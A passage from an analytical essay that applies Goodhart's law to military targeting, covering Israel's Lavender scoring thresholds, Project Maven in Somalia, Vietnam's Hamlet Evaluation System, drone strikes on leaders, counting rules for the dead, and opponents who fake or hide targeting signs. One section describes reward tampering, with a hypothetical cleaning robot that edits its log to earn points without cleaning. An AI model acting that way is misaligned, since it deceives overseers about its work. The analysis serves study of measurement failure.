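A scoring system with an adjustable threshold almost certainly existed, though the evidence for some other parts of the account is weaker. +972 obtained footage of a private 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which "Colonel Yoav", the Israeli officer who ran Unit 8200's data science centre, said his unit ranked people by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He added that humans make the final decisions, as the military maintains.

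The anonymous officers are the main source on how carefully they made those decisions after 7 October, and the claim that they lowered the threshold on slow days comes from B. Ynetnews quotes an intelligence officer on the pressure for targets and repeats the 90 percent figure, and Fortune (2024) summarises the investigation, but both rely on the same reporting and so don't add independent support.

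Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* describes separate evidence, which the organisation found in May 2024 in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website. The military had apparently published this data by mistake, and it seemed to come from systems for monitoring people's movements and projecting how many civilians an attack would harm. The data confirms that the military used software to estimate risks to civilians, but not that it used Lavender as the officers described.

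The officers' account of how the system worked is probably right. It is detailed, some of the officers defended what they did, and the lecture confirms the central mechanism. It is less certain how often the threshold fell, and by how much. The military has not published a record of its thresholds or the results of its checks at each one.

### Maven in Somalia

Israel's figures come from the people who used the system, while outsiders have tried to measure what happened in Somalia after the US military introduced a different one. The military began using Project Maven's image-recognition software at Baledogle, an air base in Somalia, in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports an analysis by The Intercept and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. The analysis compares Airwars' records for the two years before and the two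 years after that date. *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives these figures from the analysis, and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

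Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes, and about 19 from the higher rate of deaths per strike.

The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weak evidence of worse targeting. The proportions imply about 9 harmful strikes before and a little over 30 after. With numbers that small, even if the underlying risk had stayed the same, a difference at least as large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. But the figures also don't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer.

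The main difficulty is that the rules changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) explained that this removed the requirement for near certainty, before a strike, that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and used private contractors more.

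About nine months of the "before" period fell under the looser rules, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate their effect from Maven's. Examining those nine months separately would help, because if strikes and deaths had already reached their later levels by the autumn of 2017, Maven could not have caused the increase.

Policy seems to have affected the number of strikes more than software did. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* cites the think tank New America's counts of 48 strikes in Somalia during Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term and 51 under Biden. Strikes fell by three-quarters under Biden even though the US military still had Maven.

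People can also lower a threshold when there is no score to adjust. In The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, a drone pilot who served in Somalia in 2018 describes "wickets", or conditions that a crew had to meet before a strike, such as the absence of civilians or contact with a known enemy. He says crews normally had to meet five in Afghanistan, and that the requirements were looser in Africa. This is one man's recollection, but the lower standard of evidence he describes doesn't depend on Maven.

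Bot Mutiny, citing Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

Better detection can also lead to more mistaken strikes, because a more sensitive detector gives commanders more decisions to make about what is an enemy target. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, a farm labourer named Barakat, said it killed two of his friends and blew off his right arm as they drove home from work. The US military rejected his claim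 of harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating a vehicle near the raid as an enemy one.

Palantir, which supplies the current Maven Smart System, told The Intercept and Airwars that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. The Pentagon could test this claim, since it presumably knows which strikes used Maven, but it rarely discloses which ones did. In February 2024, a Central Command official said that Maven had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq. Airwars describes this as the first public statement that Maven was used in individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted that those strikes caused one civilian casualty.

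It may soon be impossible to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not in American campaigns. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, says that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, which would leave very few strikes without it for comparison. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the system a "program of record", which gives it long-term status and is meant to secure its funding.

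### What a production target adds

Lowering a threshold is not, on its own, one of the four Goodhart effects. The additional mistakes are regressional because they come from noise that was already in the scores, but the relationship between score and membership doesn't change. In the invented example, a man with a score of 2 is equally likely to be a member whether the threshold is 3 or 2. The force has accepted more mistakes in exchange for finding more members.

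A demand for more targets can produce a Goodhart effect in the performance measure, because commanders want military effect but count targets per day. An analyst can raise the count slowly by investigating more people, or almost instantly by lowering the threshold. If analysts meet the demand by accepting weaker cases while commanders believe the extra targets are as good as the earlier ones, this is a cobra effect. If commanders know how much the error rate will rise and order the lower threshold anyway, they have decided to kill more people who are not lawful targets. The fault then lies in their goal, and nobody has gamed the measure. B.'s remarks about the shouting suggest a cobra effect, but they don't establish what his superiors knew.

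A fixed quota also lowers the threshold over time, because the force uses up its strongest cases first. "We finished [killing] our targets very quickly," B. said. In the invented example, the threshold would keep falling if the force had to attack about 5,400 men each month, always chose the highest scorers who remained, and learned nothing new about anyone.

| Month | Threshold needed | Share correct among that month's targets |
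|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 88% |
| 2 | 2.58 | 67% |
| 3 | 2.32 | 52% |
| 4 | 2.13 | 41% |

By the fourth month, most of the targets are not members of the group, although more than half of its members are still alive. Headquarters sees the same output every month. In a real war, analysts would also gather new evidence, which would slow the decline, but a quota leaves them less time for this.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends confirming a model's identification with other intelligence unless the model's certainty is close to 100 percent. That would protect people whose scores are near the threshold, who need it most, provided the other intelligence doesn't come from the same phone as the model's data.

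A force that wants to lower its threshold can first investigate a random sample of only the people it would add. In the invented example, a sample of 200 of the 14,000 men with scores between 2 and 2.5 would be enough to estimate the share correctly identified, which is 41 percent, to within about 7 percentage points. Investigating each man in the sample as thoroughly as the Israeli army once investigated senior commanders would take time, and a force with a daily quota would have to miss it while waiting for the results.

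## Causal effects of strikes and counting rules

Mistakes in a target list don't change the world by themselves, but a strike kills people and destroys homes, so it can change what the sign was supposed to track. The rule a force uses to classify the dead can also break the link between proxy and goal, even without affecting the enemy.

### Security scores and bombing in Vietnam

The bombing of South Vietnam provides unusually good evidence of how strikes affect the places they hit. In 1967 the United States and South Vietnam introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System, which graded the country's hamlets by how secure they were from the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. At first, American district advisers gave each hamlet a letter from A (very secure) to E (very insecure) based on their own impressions. Two studies in 1968 found that the letters didn't always match actual conditions, so the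 United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective system. From July 1969, advisers and their staff answered 169 monthly and quarterly questions about security, politics and the economy.

Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed how a mainframe computer turned the answers into a grade:

1. The program grouped most of the questions into 19 topics. For each topic, it began by treating the five grades as equally likely.
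2. It updated those probabilities with Bayes' rule, using tables of how likely each answer would be in an A hamlet, a B hamlet and so on.
3. It counted an A as 5 points and an E as 1, calculated the expected number of points, and rounded that to a whole number.
4. It combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one overall grade.

The method was less rigorous than it looked. For at least one topic, the probabilities came from a survey of field officers, whose answers varied widely. The designers discarded the most extreme answers and averaged the rest.

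Air force planners considered several factors when they allocated bombing missions each week, including the overall grade, enemy movements and the position of friendly troops. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to real-time intelligence, so the grade could influence how they were allocated.

The rounding created something close to an experiment. A hamlet that scored 4.4999 on a topic received a 4 and one that scored 4.5001 received a 5, so two nearly identical hamlets could end up with different overall grades. Planners never saw the unrounded scores. Dell and Querubin recovered the original answers from computer tapes and the probability tables from uncatalogued documents, and used them to calculate the unrounded scores. They could then compare about 12,000 hamlets just above or below a threshold using a regression discontinuity design, which treats cases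 on either side of a cut-off as alike except for the cut-off's consequences.

In the next quarter, falling just below a threshold raised the share of months in which air or artillery fire struck near a populated area by 5.4 percentage points, against an average of 28 percent. Hamlets just above and just below the thresholds had come under fire about equally often before the computer assigned the grades. There was also no gap after the 1969 grades, which the computer calculated but nobody distributed. The grade did not seem to affect where ground troops went. So if hamlets just below the thresholds later had more insurgents as well as more bombing, the bombing is probably the cause, and dividing the difference in insurgents by the difference in bombing gives the size of its effect.

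| Outcome until the US withdrawal | Average in the sample | Effect of average bombing compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Village has an active Viet Cong guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 percentage points |
| Viet Cong political organisation is active | 25% | +25 points |
| Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians in a given month | 16% | +9 points |
| Local government systematically collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
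| Residents have access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points |

The guerrilla squads were made up of part-time fighters from the village, so the increase can't simply reflect insurgents moving in from elsewhere. Dell and Querubin found little sign that bombing one village made its neighbours more secure. They think the bombing backfired probably mainly because of grievances over civilian deaths, though economic damage may also have contributed.

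The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on guerrilla squads runs from about 5 to 49 percentage points. The results also apply only to hamlets that planners bombed because of a slightly lower grade. When planners had detailed intelligence on an important target, they would have bombed it regardless of its grade, so the study can't measure the effects of those strikes.

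### A score that remained accurate

Bombing made hamlets less secure, which lowered their next grade and made further bombing more likely. The grade correctly fell where the Viet Cong grew stronger, but some of those insurgents were there because of earlier bombing. A planner who checked the grade against conditions on the ground might still have concluded that it identified the right hamlets.

This makes the case an awkward fit for the causal effect. The grade's link to insurgent control held up reasonably well, but bombing insecure hamlets did not produce the military effect the force wanted, which was to weaken the insurgents. The case still passes Garrabrant's test, because the additional insurgents would not have appeared if the planners had graded the hamlets without bombing them. It also resembles the example of the energy planner whose windmills slow the wind, since in both cases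 planners could measure correctly and still defeat their own purpose.

The planners needed to know what would have happened to the bombed hamlets without the bombing, and they could not have learned this from those hamlets' scores, even if the scores had been perfect.

Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The US Army commanded one side and relied on heavy firepower. The Marines commanded the other and put more effort into development aid and small units that lived in the villages. Hamlets just inside the Marines' region suffered fewer attacks and were less likely to have a Viet Cong presence. This difference is consistent with the bombing results, though other differences between the two services may explain part of it.

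### Killing leaders

The leader of an armed group is usually a lawful target, and a force that looks for him by name doesn't rely on a pattern that thousands of other people may fit. But his rank is also a proxy, because the force assumes that killing a more senior member will weaken the group more.

The effect of a leader's death is hard to judge from what happens afterward, because governments tend to target leaders at particular moments, such as when a war has reached a stalemate. Some researchers therefore compare attempts that removed a leader with attempts that failed. Attempts often fail by chance, for example because the leader has just left the building, so the groups whose leaders survived show roughly what would have happened to the other groups if their leaders had survived too.

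*The Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation in Combating Insurgencies*, a 2012 International Security policy brief by Patrick Johnston, argues for killing or capturing insurgent leaders. Johnston examined 90 counterinsurgency campaigns from 1975 to 2003 and found 118 attempts to remove a top leader, of which 46 succeeded. Removing the leader raised the chance that the campaign would end within a year by roughly 25 percent. Governments were almost 33 percent more likely to defeat the insurgents in years when an attempt succeeded than in years when one failed. Insurgents who lost a leader also tended to carry out fewer attacks and kill fewer people.

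Rigterink (2020), in *The Wane of Command*, reached a less favourable result with a similar design. She studied American drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015 that targeted leaders of 13 armed groups, and compared 15 hits with 30 misses. Groups carried out more attacks worldwide after a hit than after a miss. The difference was statistically significant in three of the following six months, when it ranged from 47.7 to 70.3 percent.

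Hits and misses looked similar in almost every respect she checked, including the leader's importance and the amount of earlier drone activity. Hits did become more common over time, but she controlled for that. The result rests on only 15 hits, but biased reporting is unlikely to explain it. If hits had no effect, the media would have had to report every attack after a hit but only about 65 percent of attacks after a miss to produce even one significant month with 95 percent certainty.

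Both results can be true. Johnston mostly measured how wars ended across many countries, while Rigterink counted attacks over six months by groups based in one region. A group might attack more after losing its leader and still be closer to defeat. The age of the group may also matter. Price, who first published research on the subject in 2012, found that removing a leader does less to shorten a group's life the older the group is, and may eventually make no difference. The best-known groups in Pakistan's tribal areas, al-Qaeda and the Taliban, were already well established when the drone campaign began.

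Differences in how groups are organised may also help explain the mixed results. *Lethal Targeting and Adaptation Failure in Terrorist Groups* (2024) uses letters from bin Laden's compound to argue that leaders can find ways to evade surveillance, but lower-ranking members resist adopting them. Leaders of decentralised groups struggle to enforce the changes, so strikes may stay effective against these groups for longer.

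Mahmood and Jetter (2023), in *Gone with the wind*, used wind to estimate how 420 American drone strikes in Pakistan between 2006 and 2016 affected terrorism, whether or not the strikes targeted leaders. MHRC's *Killing to Multiply?*, a plain-language account of the research, explains that there were fewer strikes on windy days and that neither strikes nor terrorism can affect the wind. Changes in terrorism that track the wind should therefore be effects of the strikes, provided that wind in the tribal areas does not affect later attacks in any other way. Mahmood and Jetter estimate that strikes caused up to 19 percent of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan in those years. *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"* reproduced all of their results and reported that the main finding was robust in further tests.

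Other researchers have found that drone strikes reduced violence in the tribal areas. Rigterink points out that those studies can't account for attacks that groups based there carried out in other parts of Pakistan and abroad. Overall, the evidence suggests that killing a leader can help end some insurgencies, particularly young ones, but that drone strikes in Pakistan probably led to more terrorism in the short run. A target's rank is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of killing him.

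Rigterink's explanation for the rise in attacks fits the causal effect better than the Vietnam case does. She argues that operatives often want more violence than their leaders do, and that a new leader has less control over them. After a hit, groups carried out more attacks on civilians and more unclaimed attacks, and were more likely to splinter or fight among themselves. Claimed attacks and attacks on military targets also rose, which suggests that some groups may have been trying to show they could still fight.

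If she is right, killing a leader can make the number of attacks a misleading measure of an enemy's strength. While a leader controls his operatives, that number partly reflects what the organisation can do and what it has decided to do. Killing him removes the control that connected the number to the organisation, so a rise in attacks may now mean that the organisation is falling apart. This is Manheim and Garrabrant's intermediary case. The rise still harms the people who live near the attacks, even if the group is weaker.

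### Men counted as combatants

Rigterink also had to decide who counted as a leader. Reports compiled by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, described 137 strikes as aimed at a named leader. A Stanford University project that profiles militant groups independently of drone strikes recognised the target as a leader in only 45 of those strikes. The Stanford profiles may omit some minor commanders, but Rigterink notes that American agencies have an incentive to exaggerate a man's importance after a drone has killed him.

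A force that classifies the people it kills can manipulate the metric by which its strikes are judged. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate metric manipulation with a teacher who changes students' grades, so the grades no longer show what the students have learned.

In 2012 the New York Times reported, citing several officials, that when the Obama administration counted civilian deaths from drone strikes, it treated all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants "unless there is explicit intelligence posthumously proving them innocent". One official called this "guilt by association", while counterterrorism officials argued that people close to known terrorists were probably combatants themselves.

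The Office of the Director of National Intelligence later disputed this description in reports on strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, writing that the government did not deem all military-age males near a target to be combatants. It counted between 64 and 116 non-combatant deaths from 473 strikes between January 2009 and the end of 2015, or about 3 to 4 percent of all deaths. Independent estimates for Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia over roughly the same years ranged from about 7 to 15 percent. The office attributed the gap to intelligence that outside groups lacked and to misinformation spread by militants.

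Both accounts could be accurate. The rule the Times described exempted men whom intelligence cleared, so even under that rule the government would not have deemed every man a combatant. The official statement doesn't settle the crucial question of how the government classified a dead man it knew nothing about.

Leaked documents on Operation Haymaker, an American special operations campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan, point to a similar practice. The Intercept reported in 2015 that its air strikes killed more than 200 people between January 2012 and February 2013, of whom at most 35 were the intended targets. The military labelled the others "enemy killed in action". According to the outlet's source, the military kept that label unless evidence emerged that a man had not been an enemy.

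Someone who was not the intended target may still have been a fighter, since commanders often travel with armed men, but the label can't show how many were. The record would have looked much the same whether less than a fifth of the dead were enemies or all of them were.

### How the rule hides mistakes

Suppose a force kills 1,000 men and counts each of them as a fighter unless someone later proves otherwise. The recorded error rate is then

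recorded error = true error × chance that someone proves a wrongly killed man innocent

That chance is likely to be small if the force doesn't visit the site. The table assumes 2 percent.

| Men killed who were not fighters | Mistakes on the record | True error | Recorded error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 10 | 50% | 1% |
| 900 | 18 | 90% | 1.8% |

A force that kills the wrong man nine times out of ten would report that 98 percent of its targets were correct. If it put half as much effort into investigating and so proved half as many men innocent, its recorded error rate would also halve. If it stopped investigating, its recorded error rate would fall to zero in every row.

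Officials who adopt such a rule may sincerely believe that most men near a known militant are militants. If so, they have made a regressional mistake about who the men are, not a deliberate falsification. But the rule also prevents them from discovering the mistake, because their record will appear to confirm the belief whether or not it is true.

### Named fighters and total deaths in Gaza

Israel's figures for the war in Gaza depend heavily on the counting rule. *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, reports figures from a classified Israeli military intelligence database. The database listed 47,653 people whom the military considered active in the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. By May 2025, the military believed it had killed about 8,900 of them, 7,330 for certain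 and 1,570 probably.

Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. If its count included all 8,900, the remaining 83 percent of the dead were not on the list of fighters. Counting only the listed fighters whose deaths were certain raises that share to 86 percent.

Israeli officials had publicly given much higher numbers of dead militants, including 17,000 in August 2024 and 20,000 in January 2025. A security source told the investigation that the army's earlier figures were estimates based largely on officers' reports from the field. The database required specific intelligence about each person whose death the military considered certain. The stricter method therefore counted about half as many dead militants, even though the war had continued for months after the earlier figures were given.

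An intelligence officer who accompanied troops put it bluntly: "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death." If he had believed the brigade's reports, he said, it would have killed 200 percent of the Hamas operatives in the area. In one case in Rafah, a battalion recorded about 100 people it had killed as terrorists, but one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed. (An unarmed man may still be a lawful target if he belongs to an armed group, so his testimony doesn't prove that 98 civilians died.)

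Manheim and Garrabrant treat the teacher's grades as metric manipulation only if the teacher directs the system. By the same logic, a counting rule set at the top is metric manipulation. If a battalion inflates its reports because its superiors reward high counts, the result is a cobra effect.

The 83 percent figure also depends on a counting rule. It counts everyone the military could not name as a civilian, which is roughly the reverse of the rule in the New York Times report. A force that killed 900 fighters and 100 civilians, but could name only half of the fighters, would record an error of 55 percent when the true error was 10 percent. The investigation's sources said that the database missed fighters the military could not identify and men who fought without belonging to either group. But the health ministry's count probably missed many deaths, which could raise the civilian share.

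Israeli officials have given a ratio of two civilians killed for every militant. For that ratio to be correct, about 17,700 of the 53,000 dead would have to be militants. About 8,800 of them would be unnamed, or roughly one for every militant whom the database recorded as certainly or probably dead. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has claimed a ratio of one to one, which would require about 17,600 unnamed militants. The true civilian share is probably somewhat below 83 percent, but it would match the official ratios only if the number of unidentified fighters were very large.

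The Israeli military confirmed that the database exists. In its first reply, it did not dispute the findings and called the count "a complex intelligence process". Three weeks later, when the Guardian asked about the same data, the military said the figures were incorrect and did not reflect the data in its systems. It did not explain the change or publish its own figures.

### A system that can alter its own score

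Reward tampering is the equivalent failure in a learning system. For example, a cleaning robot could earn a point for every room its log lists as clean. If the robot can edit the log, it can earn every point without cleaning anything. Training would then make it better at editing the log without improving its cleaning.

A force that decides which of the people it killed were enemies can edit its own log, as the robot can. Unlike the robot, it may have adopted its counting rule without searching for a shortcut. Its officers also still see evidence that the rule doesn't affect, such as attacks that continue after the enemy is supposedly dead. But the force learns from its record too, and if analysts read that 98 percent of past targets were correct, they have little reason to change their criteria.

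The record could do more damage if developers used it to train a target-generation system. Every farmer the force had labelled an enemy would become a training example of one, and the system would search for more people with phones and routines like his. Under the same counting rule, the force would record almost no errors from those strikes either.

### Letting someone else measure the outcome

A force that assesses its own strikes has a stake in the result. It can address this by having people outside the chain of command, who have no such stake, find out who died and what the strike achieved.

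American advisers supplied many of the answers in the Hamlet Evaluation System, and they might have exaggerated insurgent activity to justify bombing or played it down to show that bombing worked. Dell and Querubin therefore also used a survey in which Vietnamese interviewers each month questioned 15 randomly chosen people in each of six randomly chosen hamlets per province. Residents of hamlets below the score thresholds reported more Viet Cong terrorism and rated the local police as less effective. The survey was a joint American and South Vietnamese project, so it was not fully independent, but bomber crews and their commanders did not supply the answers.

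Outside investigators who can't reach the site of a strike may also have to rely on doubtful reports. Rigterink notes that militants in Pakistan often sealed off drone strike sites, and that local media commonly published high civilian death tolls without evidence. It helps if several organisations work from different sources. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reports data from Acled, an independent organisation that tracks political violence. The data implied that about 94 percent of the people Israeli forces had killed in Gaza since March 2025 were civilians. That covers a different period from the database, so the two figures can't confirm each other exactly, but both are far from the official ratios.

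Those who count the dead should record unidentified people separately. If investigators confirm that 300 of 1,000 dead men were fighters and 200 were civilians, the error rate is between 20 and 70 percent. That range is unsatisfyingly wide, but it reflects what is known, and the force can narrow it by funding more investigation. If a rule counts the other 500 as fighters, the reported error rate starts at 20 percent, and more investigation can only raise it and make the force look worse.

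Measuring military effect also requires a comparison. An independent survey that visited only bombed hamlets in Vietnam would have found many insurgents, and a general could have taken that as a reason for more bombing. To measure the bombing's effect, the surveyors would also have had to visit similar hamlets that had not been bombed.

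## Opponents and informers who exploit the criteria

Once people outside a force learn which signs it uses to identify targets, they can deliberately make those signs unreliable. A fighter can stop showing a sign, or fake it so that the force attacks something worthless. Someone can also plant a sign on another person, who then becomes a target.

All of these are adversarial effects. David Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists close equivalents for AI systems under input spoofing and filtering. An opponent can feed a system false evidence or let it see only the true evidence that suits him.

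### Phones that change hands

In February 2014 The Intercept published an interview with a former drone operator from the task force that hunted senior suspects for the US military's Joint Special Operations Command. He said the National Security Agency located a suspect's SIM card or handset, and American forces then raided or struck whoever was holding it. The Intercept's *A Visual Glossary* describes one of the tools, a simulated phone mast on a drone that forces a target's phone to connect, revealing its position.

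Some Taliban leaders worked this out. According to the operator, they would put their unit's SIM cards in a bag at a meeting, mix them up and hand them out again. Other targets had as many as 16 cards linked to their names.

If ten men swap SIM cards at random, the leader has a one in ten chance of getting his own back. A force that tracks his card will probably find one of his men instead. That man may well be a lawful target too, so the swap need not increase the share of strikes that hit civilians. But the force loses the military effect it expected from killing a leader.

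Lending a phone is more dangerous for civilians. The operator said that some targets who didn't know they were being tracked lent their phones to friends, spouses and children. Nobody is exploiting the criterion here, so the error is regressional, like the mistake about a SIM card that preceded the Takhar strike.

The operator is anonymous, and the story of the bag rests on his word. Leaked documents and a named former sensor operator support his broader account of phone tracking. He insisted that the sign had led to terrorists and bomb-making networks, but he had also come to regard the drone program as little more than "death by unreliable metadata", a phrase from the headline of Techdirt's *New Whistleblower Reveals NSA Picking Drone Targets Based On Bad Data* (2014).

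A force may not notice the swap even after the strike. The Intercept's *Firing Blind* describes a Pentagon study of operations in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. Drones stayed over the site to film it and to collect evidence of whether the target's phone had been eliminated. If another man was carrying the leader's card, its signal would still stop as the analysts expected.

### Sensors and decoys

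The war in Laos is a well-documented case of opponents trying to fake a sign used for targeting. From 1968 to 1972 American aircraft attacked trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the jungle roads by which North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) explains how a network of sensors helped to find them. Aircraft dropped about 20,000 sensors, most of which detected engine noise or ground vibration. Other aircraft relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where computers and analysts worked out a convoy's speed and direction. Bombers could then attack the stretch of road where the trucks were expected to be. Brigadier General William Evans told reporters in 1971 that "we never actually 'see' the trucks".

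Wind, thunder and frogs set off the sensors. The North Vietnamese added to these false signals by driving animals along the trail and hanging buckets of urine in the trees, since one type of sensor detected people by smell. Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history, cites a North Vietnamese general who believed his side could recognise a sensor drop because the aircraft dived at a shallower angle and the object fell more slowly. Soldiers could then search for the sensors and destroy them, avoid them or set them off falsely, perhaps with a recording of truck noises.

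The Air Force reported enormous numbers of trucks destroyed or damaged, and other agencies did not believe the figures. Staff of a Senate subcommittee wrote in 1971 that most American officials, including Air Force officers, discounted the figures by about 30 percent. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75 percent. The table applies both discounts to the Air Force's figures.

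| Dry season | Trucks claimed | After a 30% discount | After a 75% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

Neither discount came from counting wrecks, and Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the larger one arbitrary. The Senate staff noted that the last year's claim greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam, but the Air Force historian Eduard Mark found a rough match between the claims and North Vietnam's truck imports. Nalty puts those imports at fewer than 6,000 a year from 1968 to 1970. That is hard to reconcile with 36,000 trucks over three seasons unless crews hit many trucks more than once, which could happen because damaged trucks can return to the road. A large discount therefore seems right, at least for trucks destroyed outright.

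The animals and the tape recorders probably explain little of the difference. Project CHECO, an Air Force program that documented operations during the war, estimated that in the 1969–70 season the centre passed only 4 percent of the truck movements it processed to the airborne command post. About one-eighth of those, or one in 200 of all the movements processed, reached a strike aircraft or the controller directing it. Gunships, the deadliest truck killers, mostly found their own targets with infrared and night-vision equipment. A false sensor signal could therefore seldom draw bombs by this route, though it did waste analysts' time.

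Commando Bolt used sensor signals more directly, to guide aircraft to a point on the road at night. Major General Alton Slay, who oversaw operations for the Seventh Air Force, doubted that anyone could prove it had killed a single truck. Bombs might fall on an empty road because a trick or a frog had set off the sensors, or because an estimate of speed was wrong, and the result looked much like bombs falling on a convoy. The sensors were part of a targeting criterion, but the truck count was a performance measure and could be wrong even if the sensors worked well.

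The North Vietnamese seem to have hurt the Americans in Laos more by hiding traffic than by faking it. They built a mile or two of new road a day, much of it under camouflage, and the sensors covered only the roads the Air Force had found. In 1972 the network failed to detect North Vietnamese tanks that came down the trail into South Vietnam. C. V. Sturdevant, an Air Force analyst who reviewed the failure, blamed his colleagues rather than the sensors, because he thought they had wrongly assumed they were watching most of the traffic.

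The number of tanks destroyed in NATO's 1999 air war against Yugoslavia was also disputed. Yugoslav forces in Kosovo hid their vehicles and put out dummy tanks and guns. American officials initially claimed about 120 tanks destroyed, and a NATO assessment that September lowered the figure to 93 successful strikes. In May 2000 Newsweek reported that an unreleased Air Force study had found only 14 destroyed tanks. NATO's defenders replied that the Yugoslavs had had time to remove wrecks. The gap between 93 and 14 therefore includes missing wrecks and doubtful claims as well as hits on decoys. But a pilot who hits a convincing dummy films what looks like a burning tank, so without an inspection on the ground the strike is recorded as a hit on a real one.

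A phone can also be a decoy. Lieutenant General Michael Flynn, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told The Intercept that signals intelligence is "an easy system to fool". He said a known target in Somalia could announce in coded language that "the wedding" would happen within 24 hours and put Europe and the United States on alert for nothing. He wanted other sources, such as human informants, to confirm signals intelligence, though informants may have their own motives.

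### Neighbours, rivals and partner governments

If a force acts on tips, an accusation counts as evidence, and a false one is easy to make. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argues that much of the killing in civil wars comes from an exchange between armies and local informers. An army needs to know who is helping the enemy, and only local people can tell it. Some tell the truth, while others use the army to settle quarrels over land, money or marriage.

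Kalyvas also argues that people weigh the risk of revenge before they denounce anyone, so they inform mainly where one side has enough control to protect them. If he is right, a sudden rise in tips may mean only that informing has become safer. In that case, a commander who concludes that there are more enemies will search for some who do not exist.

American forces met this problem within months of arriving in Afghanistan. In January 2002 special forces raided two compounds in Khas Uruzgan, in the south of the country, killing at least 16 people and capturing 27. The Pentagon later acknowledged that they were not Taliban or al-Qaeda members and released the prisoners. Afghans from the area blamed false information from local rivals, an explanation that the journalist Anand Gopal supports in *No Good Men Among the Living* (2014). An informer could exploit American targeting methods in this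 way knowing only that the Americans were looking for Taliban and could not recognise them.

A careful informer will not choose his victim at random. Manheim and Garrabrant's model of adversarial misalignment fits him well. They name it after Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's warning that people corrupt the indicators used to make decisions about them. The agent ranks the possibilities by

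agent's goal × X

Here X is the part of the regulator's proxy that doesn't reflect the regulator's goal, in this case how guilty an innocent man looks. The agent's goal is how much the informer would gain from the man's removal. Because the two are multiplied, a man is worth denouncing to the informer only if he looks guilty and the informer would gain from his removal.

Suppose a trader has 20 competitors, and Taliban fighters regularly phone two of them to buy fuel. The trader denounces those two. Analysts check his tip against phone records, find the calls and conclude that a second source has confirmed the tip. The records are accurate, and the trader had no access to them. But he chose those two men because he expected their phone records to look incriminating, so the calls are much weaker evidence than they would be against a man denounced for some other reason. To test a tip usefully,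 a force needs evidence that the informer could not have anticipated.

Governments can be informers too. According to The Intercept, signals intelligence made up more than half of the intelligence used to develop targets in Yemen and Somalia in 2012, and foreign partners supplied much of it. The military had few ways to check what they supplied. Each month it received 50 reports of mobile phone data from Yemen, compared with 8,900 from Afghanistan. In a later report, John Abizaid, a retired general, and Rosa Brooks, a former Pentagon official, asked how the United States could be sure that a partner was not using it against domestic political enemies.

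In 2011 American officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had killed a local governor in Yemen because Yemeni officials had not told them he would be at a gathering of al-Qaeda figures. "We think we got played," one said. The Yemeni government disputed the report. If the Americans were right, leaving out the governor's name was enough to mislead them, and what the Yemenis did say about the gathering may have been true.

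### Why hiding and planting compound each other

Fighters who hide drop off a target list, and planted evidence adds people who aren't fighters. Either one lowers the share of listed people who are fighters, even if the threshold for listing stays the same, and both together lower it further.

A hypothetical district has 200 fighters and 10,000 other men. At first, 80 percent of the fighters and 1 percent of the others show a sign that gets them flagged. Then half of the flagged fighters learn to hide it, and informers plant it on 100 men who did not show it before.

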